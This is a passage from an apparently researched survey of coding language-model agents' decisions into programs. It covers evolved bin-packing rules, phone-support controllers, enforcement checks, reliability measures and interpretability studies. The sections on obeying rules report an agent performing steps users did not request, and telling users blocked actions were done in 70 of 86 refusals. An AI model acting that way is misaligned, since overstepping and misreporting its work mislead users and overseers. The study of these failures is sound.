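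| Space left in the bin after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.90 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

Anyone can look up a score, so the program is simulatable, but it takes some thought to see what it does. An empty bin always has more than 21 units left after the item goes in, so a bin with a score of 0.99 is always available. The program therefore never chooses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left, and the differences between the four scores in that range have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez found that deleting ten lines of the code changes nothing.

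This gap exists because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with 15 units left can't take another item, so the space is wasted. It is better to fill a bin almost completely or to leave room for another item. The program doesn't include the minimum item size, so if the items became smaller, an engineer would have no hint that the cut-off at 21 should change too.

Once Herrmann and Pallez understood the rule, they could write it with two numbers. Their version puts each item in the fullest bin that would have less than 7 units left, or, if there is no such bin, in the first that would have more than 21 left. In 1,000 test cases, it used the same number of bins as the original 68.8% of the time and differed by one bin in the rest. They had more trouble with a second evolved program, which subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. They could not work out its behaviour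 from the code alone and had to run experiments on it.

The Liar's Dice threshold has the same problem on a smaller scale. A threshold of 20% would lead to the same decisions, so there is probably no deeper reason for choosing 30%. An engineer who wants a more cautious player can easily change the number, but still has to work out whether the change will affect any decisions.

### What a search leaves in the code

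Searches seem to produce unexplained constants regularly. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 searches in which language models repeatedly rewrote programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. A language model classified every edit, and it agreed well with a person on a sample of 200. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. Edits that added an outside software library, made the code more efficient or replaced the underlying method were more likely to raise the score, but were less common.

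In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting one and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The contest programs stayed about the same size, but they were already large at the start. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the search added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. One search removed a setting of 0.99992, put it back a few rounds later, then removed and restored it again.

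Many of the later improvements on the mathematical tasks may have come from better constants rather than better ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the searches and tuned only their constants, using 24 test runs for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole search.

The exact form of a program also seems partly accidental. In one experiment, researchers picked 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. An engineer who asks why a line was written a certain way may find that a different line would have done nearly as well.

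These searches ran for 100 rounds and weren't for agent harnesses. The Balatro searches ran for only ten, which leaves less time for leftover code to accumulate. But the cause is the same, since the score doesn't reward clear code in either case. The instructions for a search can also affect how clear the code is. *VRPAgent* (2025), which evolves rules for planning delivery routes, tells its model in capital letters not to add any comments, so the code comes without written reasons. Other prompts in the same system should make the code easier to read, because they have the model remove parts that might not matter and name unexplained numbers.

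### A warning that never reached the model

Source code can also mislead a reader when part of it never runs. Che and colleagues examined one example in detail, an edit in Meta-Harness's winning Balatro harness that never took effect. Some Balatro strategies depend on face cards, and a special round called The Plant disables every face card. The proposer had written a warning about this for the agent to see while buying cards. A condition in the code determined whether the warning went into the prompt.

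Che and colleagues searched all 517 requests that the harness sent to the model during three development games for four distinctive phrases from the warning. None of the phrases appeared. They traced this to an error in the code, rather than to the warning never being relevant in those games. The warning therefore can't explain why this harness scored higher on the development seeds.

Someone who read only the source code would have found a sensible warning and a better score, and might have assumed that the warning caused the improvement. Che and colleagues recommend checking what the model receives, or which code runs, at the points where an edit is supposed to matter. They count a change as a functional improvement only if it visibly affects one of these, whatever happens to the score.

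The check was a simple text search through saved requests. If the warning had appeared in the prompts, the search could not have shown whether the model used it. Testing that would have required playing games with and without the warning.

### Long programs and rules that read text

The part of a controller that makes decisions can be much shorter than the whole program. In phone support, the solved policy is essentially an ordered list of 14 checks. But Vatsa and Eiers's controllers are up to 1,250 lines long, and much of the code outside the decision-making part reads messages, fills in templates and carries out procedures such as taking a payment.

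The rules for reading messages also involve judgment. Suppose a customer writes that picture messages "seem to be working now, mostly". A rule that looks for certain phrases has to record the problem as either fixed or not fixed, and the policy then uses that record as if it were certain. An engineer who looks only at the policy will see the right move for the recorded state, even if the recorded state is wrong.

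Vatsa and Eiers measured how often this happens by comparing the controller's state with simulation records that the agent never sees. The rules identified the type of problem in 1,717 of 1,721 conversations and were right on 95.7% of turns about whether the problem was fixed. They were less accurate about which checks the customer had made. About one in ten of the checks they recorded had not happened, and they missed one in eight of those that had. A real support centre would find it harder to measure these errors, because it has no record of the true state of each customer's phone.

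Most of the remaining failures in phone support came from errors in reading the conversation or carrying out steps, so a reviewer should compare the recorded state with the conversation before studying the policy.

### Have researchers tested whether people understand?

Claims that programs are interpretable are much more common than tests of those claims. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) states that nobody had systematically evaluated the interpretability of policies written as code. Researchers usually printed a program and called it interpretable. The paper also notes that a neural network is in a sense a program, so writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that people can understand it.

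*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) continues that practice. It presents a readable rule for scheduling jobs on machines, which multiplies five measurements by constants such as 0.79 and −1.84, adds the results, and checks whether the total is above zero. The paper explains the rule using two of the five measurements, offers a language model as an optional explainer, and leaves studies with people to future work.

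Bashir and colleagues proposed a cheaper test that uses language models in place of people. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score measures how similarly the two programs behave. Scores fell when the researchers added lines with no effect to policies for a strategy game. This is a reason to worry about the ten unnecessary lines in the bin-packing program, and others like them. But a language model may follow code that would confuse the people responsible for it, and Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the best evidence.

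*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also avoids the cost of such studies by using measurable proxies for simulatability. It found that no single type of policy gave the best balance of performance and interpretability across tasks.

A few studies do involve people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking people to pick a formula's output from several choices, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes. *ReShap* (2026) applied a similar test to an agent, showing 50 people a decision tree and situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, then asking which action the tree would choose. This directly tests whether people can predict an agent, but with only one game and one policy, the study can't show that a tree is easier to predict than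 an alternative.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) comes closer to testing whether people can deliberately change an agent's behavior. The researchers asked people with programming experience to improve a simple simulated robot's performance by editing flawed machine-written programs in a language they had never seen. The paper concludes that people with only basic programming knowledge can diagnose and improve such programs. These programs are much smaller than a 1,000-line controller, however.

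Most evidence on larger machine-written programs is self-reported. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 people completed programming tasks both with and without a language model. All of them said they generally understand generated code less well than their own. The difference was smaller when they rated the code from the experiment. Of the 33, 18 rated both kinds the same, 12 rated their own code higher and 3 rated the generated code higher. Better tools may help. Users of *EvoMaestro* (2026), an interface for following a program search, gave it a median of 6 out of 7 for showing how the programs evolved, compared with 5 for a simpler interface.

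None of these studies compares a harness full of decision code with an agent that reasons in text, which is the comparison an engineer would need. Engineers may find generated code harder to understand than code they wrote themselves, but still much easier than a language model.

### The turns left to the model

Moving decisions into code makes the agent's behaviour easier to inspect where the code decides, but it doesn't make the model easier to understand. When the controller passes a turn to the model, the reply still comes from the same weights. The model's written reasoning can help a reviewer, but it isn't a reliable account of the decision. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 restated a poker rule correctly and then broke it.

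How much of the agent stays opaque depends on the task. In phone support with Claude Opus 5.5, most conversations in the first test set involved no model calls, so an engineer could trace every message in them to a rule. But in the SymPy experiment, nearly every turn came from the model. Although code that checks for legal moves limits what the model can do, an engineer can't tell from that code why the model chose one legal move over another.

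The turns the model still handles may also be the ones people most want explained, because they are the unusual cases, such as a message the controller's rules can't parse. The controller can at least log which replies came from the model, so a reviewer knows which ones the rules can't explain.

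## Does the agent become more reliable, and how does it fail?

An agent can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. It may obey every rule but fail its task, solve a task one day and fail it the next, or do well until a customer has a problem nobody planned for. Moving decisions into code helps most with obeying rules. Its other effects depend on how good the code is, because a program with a mistake in it repeats that mistake consistently.

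### Obeying the rules

Code that checks every action can stop any violation it can detect. Zhang and colleagues turned an airline's written policy into such a check, and no change that broke the coded rules went through. But Qwen3-235B made a wrongful change to the airline's records in 35% of conversations, down from 54% without the check. These remaining changes followed the coded rules, so they must have been wrong for other reasons, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the customer. With the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the check made no difference, because only 3.5% of conversations contained an error it could catch.

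An agent can also take steps that the rules allow but the user didn't request. In one version of the purchasing projects, users sometimes asked Qwen3.6-35B for a step whose prerequisites were unfinished. The agent should have declined, but it carried out the prerequisites and then the requested step. The code allowed each call because it was legal at that moment. The agent completed 88% of projects without an error, and 96% when the code also refused steps that the user hadn't requested.

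When code blocks an action, the agent may still tell the user that the action was done. In 70 of 86 cases where the code refused to record a step, Qwen3.6-35B's message read as if the work was done. The agent received the refusal only on the next turn. When Zhang and colleagues had the code report refusals within the same turn, none of 89 refusals led to a misleading message.

### Repeating a success

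A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass^k is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then have a 73% chance of solving a task three times in a row and a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row.

This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If an agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average success rate is also 90%, but pass^k stays at 90% however large *k* is. When tasks differ in difficulty, *p*^*k* is a lower limit on pass^k. The further pass^k is above *p*^*k*, the more the failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

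Vatsa and Eiers measured pass^3 on 60 phone-support tasks, each containing a type of fault that was in none of the training tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 played the customer.

| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | pass^3 if attempts were independent | Actual pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 67.2% | 30% | 40.0% |
| Qwen with controller | 97.8% | 93% | 93.3% |
| Qwen with controller, thinking on uncovered turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

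With the controller, Qwen failed four of 180 attempts, each on a different task, and it solved those tasks on the other two attempts. Without the controller, Qwen failed 59 attempts across 36 tasks, so many of its successes were partly luck. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts, was 27 points below its average success rate. The researchers had forecast a gap of 5 to 15 points.

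Opus with the controller also succeeded in all 180 attempts. Opus alone succeeded in all 41 attempts that the researchers ran before stopping to save money, so the test shows no reliability gain for the stronger model. The service that played the customer was down for about a day, and the researchers had to rerun more than half of the attempts in each full comparison. They had set the rule for reruns in advance.

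### How new were the new faults?

The controller could handle the new faults because the troubleshooting guide already listed a check for each one. Each check had an estimated probability of zero, so it went to the end of the list, but the controller still reached it if the phone wasn't working by then. The new faults also didn't create new states, because the state doesn't record which fault the phone has.

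This is a mild form of novelty, because the guide already explained how to find the fault and only its frequency was unknown. There would be no check for a fault that wasn't in the guide, such as a bug in a new software update.

The first version of the controller had trouble with even mildly unfamiliar tasks. On a separate set of 60 tasks with unseen faults, Qwen solved 42 (70%) with that version and 22 without a controller. The success rate with that version was 82% on its ordinary test, though that test also included a different kind of phone problem.

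The controllers' gains didn't clearly carry over to online retail. On the first set of retail tasks, the 95% interval for the controller's effect ran from a loss of 5.7 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. On the second set, a controller that treated the most likely state as certain succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts, compared with 66 for the agent alone.

Vatsa and Eiers had a warning before they ran any controller in the first retail test, when they checked whether their table of states and probabilities described the agent's behaviour. The table predicted the overall success rate quite well, at 63.6% against an actual 60.0%, but failed three of the five checks they had set.

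### A program written for a family of tasks

In phone support, a solver chose the moves. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model more freedom. In its system, ABCAgent, the model writes a program that then governs the agent, including when to call a model for a step that is hard to code.

Each program declares its parameters, the values that change from one task to the next. For example, one maths problem is to find what percentage of a 10-foot whale's length eight 3-inch fish would cover. The program stores the three numbers as parameters and computes 8 × 3/12 = 2 feet, or 20% of the whale's length. For a similar problem with different numbers, the system runs the same program with the new numbers. If that fails, the model revises the program, which must still solve the earlier tasks.

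Before accepting a program, the system tests whether the program is as general as it appears. The model generates variants of the task, such as one with more fish, and predicts how the answer should change. If the program's output doesn't change that way, the system rejects the program. This catches programs that declare a parameter but ignore it.

The researchers compared ABCAgent with an ordinary agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows pass^4 for the two customer-support domains and the share of tasks solved for the others.

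| Tasks | Ordinary agent | ABCAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM-Symbolic) | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Phone support, pass^4 | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Airline support, pass^4 | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Office web tasks with loops and branches (WorkArena-CF) | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| One-off office web tasks (WorkArena L1) | 84.9% | 62.4% |
| General assistant questions (GAIA) | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| Variants of the GAIA questions | 59.5% | 57.1% |

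Only the differences in maths and phone support met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The loss on one-off web tasks was large but less certain (p = 0.041) because there were only 31 tasks.

In phone support, most of the gain in pass^4 came from solving more tasks rather than from repeating successes more consistently. ABCAgent succeeded in 81.6% of single attempts, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary agent. If attempts were independent, these rates would give a pass^4 of only 44% and 14%. Both agents scored well above that, so both tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. In airline support, code didn't make the agent noticeably more consistent. Both agents had a success rate of 68.5%, and their pass^4 differed by one task out of 50.

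ABCAgent also had extra information in the phone-support comparison, because the model wrote the agent's program after reading transcripts of earlier conversations. In another run, adding the transcripts to the ordinary agent's prompt raised its success rate from 60.3% to 67.1%, while ABCAgent reached 78.9%. The transcripts therefore explain part of ABCAgent's advantage, but probably less than half.

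The maths result is harder to attribute to code. ABCAgent solved 92.6% of the problems by reusing an existing program, at about a seventh of the ordinary agent's cost. But in a follow-up on 1,000 of the 5,000 problems, it scored 99.1% with reuse and 99.4% without it, while the ordinary agent scored 99.7%. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that reuse improves accuracy.

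Qi and colleagues examined the failures on one-off web tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for running office processes. None of the 35 failures was a crash. In 22 of them, the program finished with the browser on a different page from the one the benchmark checks. These included 14 catalogue orders that never reached the confirmation page. The researchers suspect that the programs didn't check which page they had ended on. An agent that looks at the page before each action has more chances to notice that it isn't finished. ABCAgent also cost about 2.4 times as much on these tasks, because it wrote a new program for each one and never reused it.

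### A wrong rule, applied every time

A model that fills in 100 forms may make scattered mistakes, whereas a program with a bad line repeats the same mistake on every form. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in tasks with up to 100 records. At least 87.5% of ABCAgent's wrong entries were in fields it got wrong on at least 80% of the records. Tasks with more records had more wrong records, though not a higher error rate.

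The same pattern makes errors easier to fix. In phone support, one flaw caused 11 of the first controller's 20 failures. Vatsa and Eiers corrected the most common failure before each new version, and failures in 114 tasks fell from 20 to 12 and then to 5.

Much still depends on whether the model writes a good program, and the programs in one tournament differed greatly in quality. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis (2025) had programs compete as delivery companies, which bid against each other for parcels and then planned routes for their vehicles to deliver the parcels they had won. Language models wrote 40 of the programs, graduate students wrote 12 for a course in 2020, before ChatGPT, and researchers wrote five simple ones for comparison.

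In more than 38,000 matches, students' programs took the top five places. A simple program, which estimated an average delivery cost and bid that amount for every parcel, finished above 33 of the 40 programs written by language models. When Danassis asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's program, the new version came tenth.

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, so the ranking is weak evidence of what current models can write. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people also outperformed language models in a newer tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, but the models in that tournament submitted strategies rather than programs for running an agent. Baek's stock-control results show that a strong recent model can write excellent decision rules, at least for precisely described problems without a strategic opponent.

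The variation between programs written from the same prompt is more likely to remain relevant than the ranking. Each model wrote two programs from each prompt. In one of DeepSeek's pairs, one program won an average of 79 of its 112 matches per tournament and the other won 13. In one of GPT-5's pairs, the averages were 84 and 25. Moving decisions into code makes behaviour the same from one run to the next, but the behaviour still depends on which program the model wrote. An engineer who keeps the first program that runs without errors could easily get a bad one.

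### Misread messages

A controller can apply its decision rules correctly and still choose the wrong action if its record of the state is wrong. In phone support, the rules for reading messages sometimes recorded checks that had never happened and missed others that had. When the controller misses a check, it may waste a turn by asking the customer to repeat it, but when it records a check that never happened, it may skip that check and leave the fault in place.

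The rules also misjudged whether the problem was fixed on about 4% of turns. If these errors were independent, about half of all 17-turn conversations would contain at least one. Yet the third controller failed only 5 of 114 tasks, so most misreadings were evidently harmless or later messages corrected them. Replies to the controller's fixed questions may also be easier to interpret than those in the training conversations, which language models ran. But most errors about whether the problem was fixed recorded a failure as a success, which is dangerous because the controller then closes the conversation.

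Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when users word their requests less predictably. In their purchasing projects, a language model identifies which step each request refers to, and code then applies the rules to that step. The researchers had a different model rewrite every request in 64 projects. The first model's accuracy in identifying the right step fell from 100% to just under 98%, or about one misread request per 44-turn project.

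| What the agent received | Projects without an error, standard wording | Projects without an error, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Accurate checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction on each turn | 92% | 58% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 100% | 78% |

The new wording did no clear harm when the agent interpreted requests itself. It did much more harm when code issued instructions, because a single misread request could make the code report an unfinished step as done. The agent then followed the instruction and skipped the step. Enforcement still gave the best result, but most of the advantage of instructions over a checklist had come from requests that were easy to match.

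Errors in the stored state were even more damaging. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the code's record of finished steps and prerequisites, the success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% with 1.9. Whenever a step was wrongly marked as done, the project failed because the code blocked the agent from doing that step.

Enforcement can therefore be worse than no help. On PM-Bench, where most of the choices it blocked were correct, Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.55 with enforcement, 0.63 with only the conversation, and 0.72 with a record of its plans.

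### Opponents and changed conditions

Opponents can study a fixed program. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct a hidden program from its play, using 75 programs in five games, including poker. A model watched 20 games in each of five rounds and could also design opponents to draw out informative behaviour. It then wrote a program meant to choose the same actions as the hidden one.

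The 12 models started from a simple program and closed between 34% and 72% of the gap to the hidden program's behaviour. Poker was the easiest game, with most models closing more than 60% of the gap. GPT-5 did almost as well when it only watched as when it could design opponents, so an opponent may not need to run experiments that would reveal what it is doing.

In four of the games, models also wrote programs to beat the hidden one, and they won more often with a reconstruction than when they knew only the rules. Weaker models gained most, while stronger ones often found a good counter-strategy just by playing. Rahmani and colleagues used targets that never adapted, and a program that changes its strategy or randomises some moves should be harder to copy. They also didn't test whether a language model reasoning in text is harder to predict. It may not be, since GPT-4.1 and o3 played Liar's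 Poker deterministically and revealed their digits.

Customers could also exploit a fixed policy. The phone-support controller may transfer a caller to a person if their SIM card is locked, so a caller who learned this might falsely report a locked card to get transferred quickly.

Conditions can also change without anyone trying to exploit the agent. Vatsa and Eiers estimated that fewer than 1.7% of new conversations would reach an unfamiliar state, assuming that future conversations would resemble past ones. That assumption failed when the agent changed. Qwen with thinking and a checklist reached an unfamiliar state in 24 of 114 test conversations. If the frequency of each fault changed, the probabilities would be out of date even if no new states appeared. This matters most near a threshold, where a small error changes the decision.

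### What reduces these failures?

Handing unfamiliar turns to the model is the best-tested remedy. In the second phone-support test, this raised the number of tasks solved from 90 to 102, and to 112 when Qwen reasoned before replying. But the fallback works only if the code detects that it can't handle a turn. If a rule records the wrong fact without flagging any uncertainty, the code doesn't pass the message to the model.

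A program can sometimes detect errors in the agent's code before they do harm. In the purchasing projects, Qwen3-235B left out 68 steps under enforcement, 35 of them because the code had wrongly marked them as blocked. A separate program that checked for inconsistencies, without access to the right answers, flagged every project where this happened. If the code in those projects gave instructions without blocking actions, it would not prevent any correct work. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that the code state which step it has matched to the user's request, and ask when the match is unclear.

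Testing on new tasks catches errors that the code's author didn't anticipate. In Qi and colleagues' tasks with 30 records, programs that processed all the records in a loop filled in 63.9% of the records correctly if the system had tested them on a few invented variants of the task, and none correctly if it hadn't. One of the untested programs ignored its input and entered the same values every time. Testing on variants made almost no difference when the program didn't run the loop.

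Variants that a model invents may share its blind spots, so a final test needs tasks from another source. Vatsa and Eiers recorded a digital fingerprint of each phone-support controller before using public random numbers to draw the test tasks. They therefore could not adjust the code to suit the tasks, as can happen when a search overfits its development seeds. They drew new tasks for each version and kept the earlier results, including the first version's failure to meet its target.

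Freezing a version also makes it possible to trace a failure to the code that caused it, but only if someone keeps the code. In the tests on Mozilla's failures, the researchers overwrote one controller's file when they made the next version, so nobody can run the original again, although its fingerprint and results survive. In the SymPy experiment, they had to withdraw a first test because the controller looked up its moves under labels that didn't exist in its table. Like the Balatro warning that never reached the model, this error was in the connection between two pieces of code that were each sensible on their own.

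A frozen policy stops learning, so engineers eventually have to revise it, and a revision can break what used to work. ABCAgent requires a revised program to keep solving earlier tasks, which reduced this breakage but didn't eliminate it. On the variants of GAIA questions, later programs still solved 70% of the tasks the system had solved before, compared with 46% for programs written separately for each task. An engineer who updates a controller should therefore rerun the old tests as well as draw new ones.
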